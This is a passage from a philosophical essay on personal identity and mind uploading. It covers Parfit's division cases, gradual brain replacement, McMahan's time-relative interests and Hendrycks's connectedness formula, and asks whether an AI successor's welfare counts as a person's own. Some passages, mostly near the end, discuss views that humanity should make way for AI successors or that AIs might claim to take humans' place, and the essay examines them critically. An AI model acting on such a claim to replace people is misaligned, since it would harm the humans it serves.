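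Gradual replacement is hardest for the accounts that require something physical to last. The brainstem regulates breathing and circulation, so if a machine did that work, a defender of Olson's account might deny that the organism had survived, even though a patient with an artificial brain may seem as much a living organism as one with an artificial heart. McMahan's account depends on whether a brain can remain the same brain when none of its cells are left. This differs from the ordinary replacement of molecules in neurons, which happens inside living cells that go on working, whereas the surgeons would remove the cells. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, quoted in Schneider's *Future Minds* (2008), exaggerates when he claims that even neurons change all their molecules within a month, since their DNA lasts for life.

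The AI built from records is not the same person on any of these accounts, but it comes closer on some than on others. A diary holds too little of its author for strong psychological connectedness, but if the records were far richer, someone who accepts connectedness from any cause might have to reconsider. Relatives who talk to the chatbot every evening might also preserve the dead person's place in the family, so one of Schechtman's strands would continue after the others had ended.

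Brain transplants are awkward for Olson's view that each of us is a human animal. If surgeons moved a woman's cerebrum, the part of the brain that supports thought, into another body, most people would expect her to go with it, but Olson's account implies that she stays behind without it. His main argument for the view is that a human animal is certainly sitting in her chair and seems to be thinking. If she is not that animal, two beings are thinking her thoughts, and she cannot tell which one she is. McMahan replied that the animal thinks only by having a part that thinks, just as a car honks by having a part that honks. This makes the second thinker less mysterious, but it means accepting that none of us is, strictly speaking, an animal.

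### Connectedness and continuity

Schneider revives a problem that Thomas Reid raised in 1785 for the view that memory makes someone the same person. A general remembers capturing an enemy's flag as a young officer. The young officer remembered being flogged at school, but the general has forgotten it. If memory is the test, the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, yet the boy is not the general, which is impossible. Parfit's chain avoids the problem because the general doesn't need to remember the flogging. It is enough that he has strong links to earlier selves who had strong links to the boy.

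Suppose a woman of 20 has 1,000 memories, intentions and traits. Each decade, she loses a fifth of those she had when the decade began and gains new ones to replace them.

| Age | Left of the 1,000 she had at 20 | Kept from ten years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 800 | 80% |
| 70 | 328 | 80% |
| 170 | 35 | 80% |
| 320 | 1 | 80% |

Every decade of her life is strongly connected to the next, so psychological continuity holds from 20 to 320, but there is almost no connectedness left between those two ages. The steady rate of loss is an assumption, and real people may keep some traits for life. If 100 of the original 1,000 never faded, she would still have about 101 of them at 320.

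On Parfit's definition, someone can therefore continue to exist through a very long life but lose nearly everything that ties them to the person who wanted it. Parfit considered connectedness the more important of the two relations, and some philosophers think people should care less about their future selves as it weakens. An upload, by contrast, would have almost all of the customer's memories, intentions and traits on its first day, and the dispute is over whether it got them in the right way.

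### Dividing a person in two

Parfit's best-known argument about survival starts from a medical fact. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a patient's brain to treat severe epilepsy, and the patient lives on. Parfit supposed that the two halves of someone's brain were alike enough for either to carry their whole psychology, and that surgeons could transplant each half. Call the patient Ruth, and call the people who wake up with the halves Lefty and Righty. The argument then runs as follows:

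1. If the surgeons transplanted only the left half and destroyed the right, Lefty would be Ruth. If they transplanted only the right half, Righty would be Ruth.
2. If they transplanted both, Lefty and Righty could not both be Ruth, because they are two people and she is one.
3. Neither has a better claim than the other, so Ruth is not just one of them either. She is therefore neither.
4. Nothing is missing from Ruth's relation to Lefty when Righty also wakes up. It has the same memories, the same intentions and the same living tissue as when Lefty wakes up alone. The same goes for Righty.
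5. Whether that relation gives Ruth what matters in survival depends on what it contains, and not on what happens to somebody in the next room.
6. So Ruth has what matters in survival twice over, although she is neither of the survivors. Identity is not what matters.

In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Weir (2024) quotes Parfit's question "how can a double success be a failure?" and restates his argument using uploads. If one upload would be as good as ordinary survival, it would be absurd to dread the procedure as death just because the engineers had also loaded the scan onto a second computer.

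Olson would reject the opening step, since on his account Ruth does not go wherever her cerebrum goes. But his objection does little to show that identity matters. Ruth would probably care more about Lefty than about a living body with no cerebrum, even if she were told that she was that body. Olson himself asks in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022) whether uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it could not move us to a computer.

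The American philosopher David Lewis tried to preserve the idea that identity is what matters in survival. He thought of a person as a series of short-lived stages joined by psychological continuity. On his view, Lefty and Righty both existed before the operation and shared every stage until then, as two roads may share a stretch before a fork. Both survive, so the wish to survive and the wish for psychological continuity are the same. This view implies that what looks like one person now may be any number of people, depending on later divisions.

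Parfit replied with a case in which one of the two, say Righty, dies soon after the operation. Lefty is still alive and is psychologically continuous with the stages the two shared. So before the operation, Righty could have psychological continuity with someone alive later without surviving himself. Weir reports that Lewis conceded the point. Lewis also admitted that any cutoff for how much continuity makes one person is more or less arbitrary. It is hard to see why much should depend on an arbitrary cutoff.

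In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick argued that a later being is Ruth if it grows out of her, is close enough to her and is closer than any competitor. Lefty would be Ruth if Righty didn't exist, but if both exist and are equally close to her, neither is Ruth. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (Shkrob, 2026) proves a formal counterpart for successive AI systems. If a description treats two descendants symmetrically, no rule that uses only that description can choose between them. Nozick's theory explains how Righty's existence could affect who Lefty is, but not why Ruth should care. Parfit's argument needs only the claim that she has no reason to care.

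Ernest Sosa thinks Parfit reasons in the wrong direction. A man might treasure cubes but have no interest in solids with six square faces. When he learns that cubes are such solids, he should begin to treasure the solids, not stop treasuring cubes. Likewise, people who learn that survival is unbranched continuity should value unbranched continuity. Weir answers with the example of a man who prizes amethyst because he believes it prevents drunkenness. This man can reasonably stop prizing it when he learns that it is ordinary violet quartz.

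Which comparison fits depends on what people value in survival. Many people who have no theory of personal survival still want their friends to live, which favours Sosa's view. But his view also implies that Ruth should dread the second transplant, which is very hard to believe.

Mark Johnston makes the smaller claim that identity matters in ordinary life, but that Ruth may reasonably extend her self-concern to Lefty and Righty because her case is so strange. This seems right as a limit on Parfit's argument, since one exotic exception doesn't prove that identity never matters. But as Weir points out, it helps little for people who want to upload, because such cases would be common in their lives.

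Others, including Richard Swinburne, deny that Lefty and Righty have equal claims to be Ruth. They think personal identity is a further fact beyond anything in body or mind, perhaps the presence of an indivisible soul. Ruth might then be Lefty, even if nobody could ever find out. This view keeps identity as important as most people think it is, but it relies on something nobody can detect.

### Copying a brain and replacing one

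Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, argues that the ban on branching has an unwelcome result. Suppose the scanner at Walker's kiosk does no damage. The customer walks out as if from an ordinary brain scan, while a robot wakes with her memories. Two people are now psychologically continuous with her, so on Parfit's definition she has ceased to exist, and a harmless scan has killed her. Any of us could stop existing in the same way without noticing, since for all we know Martians are scanning us now.

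Nozick would answer that the woman who walks out is the closer continuer, because she has the customer's brain as well as her memories. Olson considers a similar answer and finds it arbitrary. If the robot can be the customer when the scan destroys her brain, why should having the brain matter when the scan leaves it intact? Inheritance can work like this, with a nephew inheriting only if there are no children, but inheritance is a convention, and whether the customer is alive doesn't seem to be.

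Olson also imagines that two societies own copies of a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The Austrian society wants to bring him back to attract visitors. The British society wants only a replica to question, because its members feel he has suffered enough for philosophy. Both would have to do exactly the same thing. Olson concludes that if uploading could revive a person, there would be no difference between reviving him and making a copy, but he thinks there plainly is one. A follower of Parfit could answer that the societies disagree only about what to call the result. That answer is consistent, but it may not satisfy a customer considering uploading who wants to know whether she will wake up.

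Many people would trust a slower procedure more. In Weir's account, David Chalmers imagines replacing a person's brain 1 per cent at a time with silicon circuits that do the same work. He argues that the person survives the first replacement, since otherwise the everyday death of neurons might be killing us. Each later step is much like the first, so the person survives them all. Chalmers adds that speeding up the process should make no difference, so even instant uploading would be survivable.

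Weir objects that surviving one step does not guarantee surviving a hundred. Someone could probably survive having 1 per cent of their brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not having all of it replaced by Lego. Silicon circuits, unlike Lego, would do the work of the old tissue, but assuming that this is enough for the patient to survive assumes what Chalmers wants to prove. Weir also reports objections by Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, who argue that the family's belief that the patient has survived is no evidence, because they would accept a perfect impostor just as readily. They add that even if someone is conscious at every moment, a new being might have replaced the patient by the end.

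Schneider argues in the opposite direction. She imagines an astronaut whose scanned brain pattern is sent to another planet, where a machine builds a replica. If the scan left the astronaut alive on Earth, the replica would clearly not be her. Schneider holds that who someone is cannot depend on whether another creature lives or dies, so the replica is not the astronaut even if the scan kills her. She then imagines a patient who has 1 per cent of her neurons replaced with silicon at each visit to the doctor. After one visit the patient is obviously still herself, but by the last she seems to be in the same position as the replica. No single visit could turn her into someone else, and Schneider infers that something is deeply wrong with the view that a person is a pattern.

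Chalmers and Schneider use the same small steps to reach opposite conclusions, which suggests that the steps prove less than either of them thinks. If removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else, then a single grain is a heap, which is false. The puzzle also affects anyone who thinks a person is a particular brain, because they too must say how much of it surgeons can replace. Parfit concluded that in the middle of such a series there may be no true answer about whether the patient is still there, which is much harder to accept about oneself than about a heap.

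Schneider extends her doubt to people who keep their brains. She asks whether someone would survive gaining a memory chip or a new sense such as echolocation, or having memories of a painful relationship deleted, and warns that enhancement might be "the technophile's alluring path to suicide". That warning seems too strong for most of her examples. A new sense need not remove any memories or intentions, and forgetting a relationship leaves thousands of other psychological links. Her doubt is more convincing for the long sequence of changes that ends in superintelligence. Each stage might be linked to the one before, but the final mind might have almost no direct links to the original person, as with the woman of 320.

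Walker uses a thought experiment to show why someone might give up the token, or particular thing, to save the type. A person will have a stroke within twelve hours that will badly damage their memory and intelligence. Aliens offer a perfect replica with healthy arteries, but only one of the two may live. Most people in Walker's informal survey said they would save the replica. He stipulates that the choice is purely selfish, to rule out the possibility that people choose the replica only to spare their families, but they may not be able to set that concern aside on request.

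Treating people as types would also solve the problem of branching, because a thousand uploads could all be the same person, as a thousand books are all *Hamlet*. *Uploads, Faxes, and You* (Goldwater, 2021) argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object of this sort, and that the leading theories of personal identity assume it is not. There is good reason for that assumption, since *Hamlet* doesn't suffer when a copy burns, but if someone tortured one of the thousand uploads, that upload would be in pain and the others would not. Someone about to be tortured would get little comfort from knowing that other copies of them were safe, so they seem to fear for the token, the particular copy they are, rather than the type.

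### The transhumanist dilemma

Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, usually give a selfish reason for uploading: it would let us escape death and enjoy a better life. They think uploading would work because they take a person to be a pattern of psychological or physical continuity, which a computer could carry on. Weir argues that this view conflicts with the selfish reason. If a person is only such a pattern, Parfit's arguments suggest that survival itself has little importance. If identity is instead a deep further fact beyond this continuity, survival matters a great deal, but nobody has shown that an upload would preserve identity.

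Transhumanists could stop appealing to survival and say instead, as Bostrom has suggested, that it may be enough if some parts or aspects of ourselves survive and flourish. Weir thinks this would attract far fewer people, and says he would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles. He adds that anyone who values the continuities for their own sake should want to keep them strong, and so prefer modest enhancements to radical ones.

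Weir is right that transhumanists often switch between the two views, but it is less clear that his dilemma should stop anyone from uploading. If Parfit is right, ordinary survival consists of the same continuities as survival by upload, so a dying woman who valued recovery less for that reason would have to value every other future less too. On his view, she has no reason to rank an upload below a natural recovery that preserved her mind equally well. On the further-fact view, she might wake up after uploading or she might die, and nobody can estimate the odds. That risk may be acceptable when the alternative is certain death, but it is a poor choice for someone with a healthy body.

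His point about modest enhancement is harder to answer. If what people have reason to want is a strong connection to their present minds, the upload worth having is one that stays much as they are. Superintelligence might still be worth wanting for other reasons, but each step towards it would weaken the connection that made uploading look like survival.

### Opinion among people who hope for revival

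Biostasis practitioners have more reason than most people to decide whether emulation counts as revival, and most of those McKenzie and colleagues questioned in 2025 held clear views. Of the 16 who favoured counting it, 13 mostly or fully expected it to be revival, and 4 of the 5 opponents mostly or fully rejected the idea. Fewer than half of the 46 people invited replied. On average, respondents estimated a 62 per cent chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive people preserved by 2025.

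McKenzie and colleagues cite another survey, in which about half of cryonicists (people who favour freezing the dead for later revival) felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. That wording is closer to Parfit's question than asking about revival is, because someone could say yes to it while believing they would die in the scanner. In the survey that asked philosophers about the teletransporter, only 7.5 per cent said there was no fact of the matter, a view close to Parfit's.

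Those who favour emulation also disagree about copies. Some hold that each copy immediately becomes a distinct person and that deleting it would be a death. Others think deletion may sometimes be permissible as long as the memories persist. This is a practical version of Walker's distinction. People who agree that emulation is revival could still disagree about whether shutting down a spare copy is killing someone.

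### Denying the self and fearing death

Parfit thought that seeing through the idea of a deep, lasting self should lessen the fear of death, and Buddhist philosophers had long said something similar. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested this in *Death and the Self* (2018). They asked 520 people, including 60 Tibetan monastics, how much of what made them who they were would stay the same in a week, a year and five years, and whether some essential core of the self lasts through life. A partly different group of 519 ticked the thoughts they used to cope with death, and one option was that no self stays the same anyway.

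| Group | Tie to future self (0–100) | Belief in a lasting core (1–7) | Use the no-self thought to cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% |
| Indian Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 9% of non-religious, 0% of Christians |

Every one of the monastics gave the lowest possible answer when asked about five years ahead, meaning that they would be completely different. They also feared death significantly more than any other group and were the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that someone else could live longer. The researchers had expected them to fear death least and to be the most generous. According to Lion's Roar's *Study Suggests Tibetan Buddhist Monastics Have an Above-average Fear of Death*, the monastics scored especially high on fear of the self's annihilation,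 a fear that the doctrine should relieve.

One explanation is that the monks had learned the doctrine without absorbing it. Jarrett (2018), in *Is death still frightening if you believe the self is an illusion?*, describes them as monks-in-training living in exile in India, so their answers may not be typical of people who have meditated for decades. The Hindus' answers also show that people may hold such beliefs loosely. Two-thirds ticked the statement that no self stays the same, but as a group they believed in a lasting core almost as strongly as Americans did.

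The comparison can't show that the doctrine made anyone more afraid, because exile or monastic training may have made death more vivid to the monastics, or anxious people may be more drawn to monasteries. But the comparison does count against the simple prediction that people who deny a lasting self will stop worrying about its end. Nichols and colleagues note that Buddhists regard the sense of self as an instinctive illusion that takes practice to dispel, and the fear of death may be at least as hard to overcome.

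Parfit's argument is about what people have reason to fear, so the monastics' fear doesn't refute it. But their fear does suggest that people who accept his view of identity might still be as frightened of the scanner as anyone else. Walker notes that Parfit himself admitted he still had some doubt about whether he would survive teletransportation, although he had argued that nothing important depended on the answer.

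## Whether a successor's good counts as one's own

Even if Parfit is right that identity is not what matters, the customer at Walker's kiosk still has to decide how much the robot's future should matter to her. Suppose she is Irene, a sixty-year-old novelist with an unfinished book. The scanner destroys her brain, and her upload finishes the book and enjoys 300 good years.

The upload's good years might count towards Irene's welfare, because the upload continues her. The finished book might also make her life go better, because finishing it was what she most wanted. Or the upload's happiness might be good only for the upload, though it would still matter, as a stranger's happiness does.

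In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) separates a person's own good from other people's by asking what could compensate that person for a burden. Benefits to someone they love can, but benefits to a total stranger cannot. He adds that a stranger's gain may still morally outweigh the burden. So someone who thinks humans should make way for happier AIs may be right that the AIs would gain more than humans lost, but humans would not be compensated for their loss.

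An example in McMahan's *The Time-Relative Account of Interests* (2023) shows why this difference matters. You could save a sixty-year-old stranger, who would then live to eighty. Or you could prevent the conception of someone who would die at sixty, so that someone else is conceived who would live equally well and die at eighty. Either act adds twenty good years to the world. McMahan thinks most people would see a stronger reason to save the stranger, because he would be worse off if you did nothing, whereas nobody would be worse off if the shorter-lived person were born.

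### Multiplying goods by ties

McMahan agrees with Parfit that prudential concern should follow the relations that normally make up identity, which come in degrees. A person's time-relative interest in a future good is the stake they have in it now. Its strength depends on the size of the good and how closely the person is tied to whoever will enjoy it.

McMahan adds bare continuity of consciousness to psychological connectedness and continuity. He imagines someone whose brain stays conscious while all their memories, beliefs and desires disappear. If they knew beforehand that torture would immediately follow, it would be rational for them to fear it. But he thinks bare continuity of consciousness alone gives little or no reason to look forward to pleasures, especially distant ones.

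This account helps explain why death is worse at some ages than at others. If death were bad in proportion to the good life it took away, it would be worst just after a person began to exist, and worse for a fetus than for a young adult. Hardly anyone believes this. On McMahan's account, the fetus loses more years but has almost no ties to the adult who would have lived them. According to a review of *The Ethics of Killing* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, such a being's own future is much like another being's future to it. Someone offered nine hundred years of posthuman life might be related to the last few centuries in a similar way.

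McMahan gives no formula, but the simplest would multiply each future good by the strength of the tie, from 0 to 1, and add up the results. Suppose a good year is worth 1 and Irene has four options. The ties in the table are invented, and the last two columns show what would count instead under all-or-nothing views of identity.

| Irene's option | Years × tie | If she cannot outlive her brain | If identity is unbranched psychological continuity |
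|---|---|---|---|
| 30 more human years | 30 × 0.8 = 24 | 30 | 30 |
| One upload, living 300 years | 300 × 0.1 = 30 | 0 | 300 |
| Ten uploads, living 300 years each | 3,000 × 0.1 = 300 | 0 | 0 |
| A million years of life for AIs shaped by her culture | 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

If Irene cannot outlive her brain, she should keep her thirty human years. If identity is unbranched psychological continuity, the single upload is best for her, but ten uploads are worth nothing to her because none of them would be her. Graded ties avoid that sudden drop, which Parfit thought absurd, but they produce a ranking few people would accept, in which the best thing Irene could do for herself is to die now and leave her money to a company that makes AIs.

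McMahan would reject that ranking. He thinks a psychological link can hold only between states of the same working brain tissue, so immediate replacement by a perfect replica would leave him no future to care about for his own sake. On his view, the last three options are all worth 0 to Irene. Parfit allowed the link to have any cause, and McMahan reports that Parfit later agreed in correspondence that no causal link was needed at all. If so, a being on a distant planet who happened to be exactly like Irene could give her as much of what matters as waking up tomorrow.

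For someone who accepts uploads, the first two ties are not far-fetched. If Irene lost a fifth of her present memories, intentions and traits each decade, her tie to her later self would average about 0.73 over thirty years and 0.15 over 300. But the choice between staying human and becoming one upload depends heavily on the exact figure, and nobody knows how to measure a tie that precisely. If her human years are worth 24, the upload is better for her only if its average tie is above 0.08.

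### Eigenism

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes a similar sum that covers every being with welfare. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wanted an account of self-interest that would suit AI systems, which people can copy, pause and merge, and he then applied it to humans. He defines an agent's interest in an outcome as

S = Σ *c*(*i*) × *w*(*i*)

Here *w*(*i*) is the wellbeing of being *i*, and *c*(*i*) is its connectedness to the agent, meaning the share of the agent's identity pattern that *i* carries. An egoist sets *c* at 1 for themselves and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets the same *c* for everyone. Hendrycks thinks the right values lie in between.

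To measure connectedness, Hendrycks treats a person's pattern as a collection of pieces of information and divides the credit for each piece equally among everyone who holds it. If Irene and her sister are the only people who remember a childhood secret, each gets half the credit. Her knowledge of English counts for almost nothing because so many others share it. From rough guesses about how people spend their time and how fast memories fade, he estimates a typical person's connectedness to themselves at 0.577, to a spouse at 0.093, to an only child at 0.085 and to a best friend at 0.020. He offers these figures only as illustrations. Taken literally, they imply that a woman should give up a good year of her own life only if her husband would gain more than six.

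If the credit is divided, Irene gains nothing from identical copies. Ten identical uploads that each held the same tenth of her pattern would each have a tie of 0.01, and together they would be worth 30, the same as one upload. But if the ten lived apart and each kept a different tenth, each would get full credit for its part, with a tie of 0.1, and the total would be 300 again. So Irene could still gain by making copies, as long as they forgot different things.

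Dividing the credit also affects people who never wanted a copy. Suppose Irene has a harmless scan and goes home, and a robot wakes with her memories. Dividing the credit roughly halves her connectedness to her own future, so a pleasant retirement should matter about half as much to her because of a robot she may never meet. This conflicts with a premise of Parfit's division argument, that the existence of someone in the next room makes no difference.

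A more basic problem is that someone can carry information about a person without continuing that person. A stalker who had memorised Irene's private letters might carry more of her pattern than most of her friends do, but his good fortune would not be hers. Her husband's welfare may matter more to her than her own, but it matters because she loves him, and she does not expect to feel his toothache. Hendrycks says that connectedness need not be a matter of identity, and he leaves open whether it should include all information or only psychological contents. His formula is more plausible as a guide to how much to care about others than as an account of whose good is one's own.

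Hendrycks thinks, however, that a person might reasonably accept a large change that weakens their tie to their later self if that self would live much better. If an enhancement cut Irene's tie from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, each later year would have to be more than four times as good for her to gain from it. Beyond some point, he thinks, the change becomes self-betrayal. If someone gives up their deepest values for money, the person who benefits from it will be largely somebody else.

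Counting lost links may overstate what a person loses by changing. Max More, a philosopher and transhumanist, argues in *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014) that concern for a later self need not shrink in proportion to the links lost. People may mind a change less if it brings them closer to their ideal selves, and their projects and principles can help sustain their concern for the later self. This fits Molouki and Bartels's finding that people felt less like themselves when they imagined failing to improve as they hoped. But if approving of a change strengthens the tie to the later self, people could increase their stake in almost any future by coming to approve of it.

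### When weak ties add up

The million years of AI life outweigh Irene's own thirty because even a tiny tie adds up over enough time. Parfit described a similar problem within one life in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book. He compared fifty superb years with an endless life barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If we add up the good in each day, the endless life is eventually better. Parfit thought the fifty years were better, and preferred to go by what a person would want when comparing the two lives as wholes. Irene could compare her options in the same way, but she would still need to decide how much a weak tie matters.

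Hendrycks relies partly on ties fading over time. If Irene's tie to her later self fell by a fifth each decade, even an endless good life would be worth only about 45 good years to her now. If an AI started with a tie of 0.001 that faded at the same rate, its million years would add only about 0.045 good years. But Hendrycks's mathematics does not determine how fast ties fade. The theorem he cites shows only that processing cannot create new information about the original, so a computer with good backups could still keep Irene's diary intact for an extremely long time. Fading also doesn't prevent many small ties from adding up to a large total. A million AIs that each started with a tie of 0.001 and lived for one year just after her death would still add about 1,000 good years, unless they had to share the credit.

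Another reply is to ignore weak ties, say those below 0.05. That excludes the AIs with ties of 0.001 but leaves the ten uploads at 300. A sharp threshold also seems as arbitrary here as it did for identity, since 300 years at 0.051 would be worth 15.3 while 300 years at 0.049 would be worth nothing.

A cap would avoid the sudden drop. If the total benefit to Irene from her weakly tied successors were capped at 20, she would do better to keep her human years, which are worth 24. With a cap of 25, a single upload would be better for her, and we cannot work out from the idea of a tie which cap to choose. A cap of 20 would also mean that after the upload's first two centuries, further good years would not benefit Irene.

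We could also refuse to add up interests across copies, and Richard Chappell's *Stacking Time-Relative Interests* (2019) offers a model. McMahan had held that we should judge an act by its effects on all the time-relative interests involved, present and future. Chappell points out that adding up one person's interests at different times would count the same loss repeatedly. Suppose one person dies at twenty and another at forty, and each would otherwise have had twenty more equally good years. The forty-year-old has had an interest in those years for twice as long, but that does not make his death a much greater harm. Chappell suggests counting only the strongest interest a person ever has in an event.

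If we applied a similar rule to copies and counted only the best one, Irene's ten uploads would be worth 30 again. But if one thrived and nine were wretched, the nine would count for nothing in her decision, although the prospect of having them as successors would surely frighten her. Taking the average would account for their misery, but then adding a happy copy would reduce the benefit to Irene if that copy was slightly less happy than the others.

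Graded ties also affect how much an ordinary person should care about their old age. On the traditional view of prudence, a rational person should care equally about every part of their future. Parfit argued that they may care less about later years to which they have only weak ties. But if a woman of twenty has a tie of 0.33 to herself at seventy, the pleasure of smoking now could outweigh nearly three times as much harm later, and most people would call that choice foolish.

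Chappell's rule lets us count the full-strength interest in being able to breathe that the smoker will have at seventy, instead of the weak interest she has at twenty. This does not mean that Irene owes anything to an upload she declines to make, because the upload will never exist, unlike the smoker's older self, who will exist and suffer. McMahan once drew a similar contrast between abortion, which prevents a fetus from ever having strong interests, and injuring a fetus, which may frustrate interests it later acquires. The drawback of this reply is that people have to act on interests they do not have yet, so their present stake in the future no longer settles what they should do.

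McMahan now thinks that explanation fails for many injuries before birth. He describes a woman born with spina bifida because her mother ignored medical advice during pregnancy. Her partner, children and work are all different from those she would have had without the condition. A life without it would have been better overall, but she might reasonably prefer her own, since little of what she cares about would exist in the other. Irene could say much the same about a splendid posthuman life, even if she agreed that it would be better. Unlike a fetus, however, she already has plans and attachments. If a posthuman life would serve those better too, she would have less reason to refuse it.

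### What a successor could do for one's desires

A successor who does not continue Irene might still give her something she wanted. On desire theories of welfare, that could make her life go better. Heathwood notes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that most defenders of these theories agree that satisfying a stronger desire does more good.

Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, although he knows they will never meet again and that his desire will not last. Suppose she succeeds years later and he never hears of it. If every desire counts, her success makes his life go better, which seems wrong. In the appendix, he rejects the same conclusion about a sick stranger who recovers.

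A more plausible theory, which Parfit calls the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life. Suppose a man strongly wants Venice to survive, and a flood destroys it after he dies. On this theory, the flood doesn't make his life worse if he only hoped the city would survive. But if he had spent fifty years trying to save it, his life's work would have been in vain. Parfit thinks it is defensible either to say that the man's life then went less well than people had thought or to deny it.

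Parfit applies the same distinction to an exiled parent who can never learn what happens to his children. On the Success Theory, his life is no worse if an avalanche kills one of them. It is worse if their lives fail because he raised them badly, since he wanted to be a good parent and was not. It makes no difference whether their lives fail before or after he dies, because he never finds out either way.

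Many people hope that AI successors will do well, whoever those minds turn out to be, much as Parfit hoped the woman on the train would. An engineer who spent forty years designing a particular AI is more like the man who worked for Venice, and the AI's success could make her life go better even if it came after her death. But the theory also counts against replacement. If someone spent their life reviving a dying language so that human children would speak it, their life would go worse if AIs replaced humanity and no such children were born.

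It also matters whether someone wants to do the thing themselves. In another version of the example, the man wants Venice to survive and also wants to be one of its saviours. An heir could save Venice without his help, but then the man would not be one of its saviours. If Irene just wants the book finished, an AI might do it for her. But if she wants to finish it herself, she can do so after the scan only if the upload is Irene.

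Suppose the upload loses interest in the novel. If the upload is Irene, she may have changed her mind about what is worth writing, and Parfit finds it plausible that people can rationally ignore desires they have lost in that way. If the upload is someone else, Irene died still wanting the book finished, and her successor has let her down.

In this case, Irene does not benefit more if her successor is happier. Her desire about the book is fulfilled once the upload finishes it. The centuries the upload lives afterward could benefit her only by fulfilling another desire about her own life, such as the desire to have created a thriving heir. So even a huge number of successor years would not automatically swamp the value of her own.

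McMahan also thinks that death can be bad for a person not only by taking away future goods but in other ways, for instance by affecting the meaning and value of the life before it. If Irene's death made much of her life's work pointless, someone who finished the book could repair some of that harm, though they could not give her back the years she lost.

### Whether continuity matters in itself

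If continuity mattered only because it served relationships, promises and projects, an upload's close likeness to Irene would be useful but not important in itself. An editor might finish her novel better than an upload that had grown bored with it. If Irene had promised to pay her sister's rent, anyone with the money could keep the promise for her. Her relationship with her sister would be harder to pass on, because the sister might not accept the upload as Irene.

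In one version of Parfit's division case, he would be neither of the two resulting people, but he would still want at least one of them to live because that person could finish his book and comfort the woman he loved. If he cared about this person only for those reasons, he would have no special reason to mind if the person were about to suffer severe pain, as long as the woman never learned of it and it didn't delay the book.

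People do not feel that way about their own pain. Irene would dread a toothache even if it came on a free Sunday and interfered with nothing. Either continuity gives her a reason to care about her future apart from her projects and relationships, or her special concern for it is unjustified.

Parfit's "Extreme Claim" is that if a person consists only of physical and psychological continuities, with no deep further fact, people have no reason for special concern about their own futures. His "Moderate Claim" is that Relation R still gives them such a reason. He thought both claims were defensible and knew of no argument that refuted either.

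The Extreme Claim is easiest to understand as the view of someone who has stopped believing in a further fact of identity. Swinburne thinks that only this fact makes survival important, and that continuity has no value in itself. Someone who agreed with him but later decided that no such fact exists could conclude that ordinary survival had never been worth special concern. The philosopher John Perry reached a similar position without believing in the further fact. According to Parfit, Perry held that a person has only the same reason to prevent their own future pain as to prevent a stranger's, unless that pain would interfere with their present projects.

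People who prefer the Moderate Claim sometimes argue that parents who love their children seem to have reason to care especially about them without being identical to them, so perhaps psychological continuity can justify special concern too. Parfit rejects this argument because someone who accepts the Extreme Claim can also ask why parents should be specially concerned about their children's futures. The fact that nearly everyone feels special concern for themselves doesn't settle the matter either, since evolution would have produced the feeling whether or not it was justified. Parfit became less concerned about his own future after he stopped believing in the further fact, but he still cared about it far more than about a stranger's.

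The Moderate Claim is still the more reasonable to act on. It fits the fact that people fear pain even when it would interrupt nothing, and it allows weaker ties to matter less without requiring a precise formula. But people who accept it must decide whether an artificial cause can preserve Relation R.

### The seven cases

| Later mind | Is its good one's own? | Can it serve one's desires or projects? |
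|---|---|---|
| 1. Oneself in old age | Yes, with perhaps a weaker stake now in distant years | Yes, while one still cares about them |
| 2. One's enhanced self | Yes, if enough of one's psychology remains | Yes, unless the change removes them |
| 3. Oneself after gradual brain replacement | Probably, if consciousness and psychology continue | Yes |
| 4. A scan-and-copy upload | Only if copying preserves what matters | Yes, if it shares them |
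| 5. An AI built from one's records | No, or hardly at all | Yes, for suitable tasks |
| 6. An AI trained on human culture | No | Yes, if one worked towards it or it carries on one's work |
| 7. An AI with no such inheritance | No | Yes, if one worked towards it or it carries on one's work |

Gradual replacement remains doubtful on McMahan's account, and the "probably" in the table depends on the new parts preserving the causal links that matter. If the new parts could not support consciousness, the patient would have no future good to enjoy, even if the body talked convincingly.

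Whether an upload's good counts as one's own depends partly on how recently one was scanned. David Velleman's *Persons in Prospect* quotes Parfit's case of an old man whose replica has lived separately for forty years. Parfit thought that leaving such a replica behind was better than ordinary death but "not nearly as good as ordinary survival". It would be about as good, he thought, if the replica were continuous with the man as he was ten minutes or ten days ago. So if Irene was scanned at forty and her upload lived separately until she died at eighty, she would have much less reason to treat its later happiness as hers than if the scan had been recent.

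More's discussion of memory explains why an AI built from a person's records would be a weak continuation of that person. He imagines acquiring some of Winston Churchill's memories but remaining timid and uninterested in politics. He would not have become Churchill, because character and values matter more than memories. A model trained on Irene's diaries would be in much the same position, though it could still finish her novel, as a human ghostwriter could.

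An AI trained on human culture might learn a phrase from one of Irene's books, but it would also learn phrases from millions of other writers. If she wanted her books to influence later minds, she would have got what she wanted, but that would not make the AI's pleasures hers.

An AI that had learned without any human inheritance would have even less connection to Irene, but if it could suffer, its suffering would still count in its own right. McMahan suggests that whether an outcome is worse for a particular individual may matter much less when the outcome involves suffering than when it involves lost benefits. Irene might reasonably care more about her own next good year than about a stranger's, but that gives her little excuse for ignoring a successor's agony.

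## Whether AI systems are humanity's descendants

Some writers on AI think AI systems are humanity's children, and that humans should therefore feel about them much as a mother may feel about her daughter. A mother does not survive in her daughter or feel her daughter's pleasures, but she may still be content to leave the world to her. If these writers are right, an AI that is not a continuation of any particular person could still have a claim on people's affection, and perhaps a claim to take their place.

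### From Moravec to the Worthy Successor series

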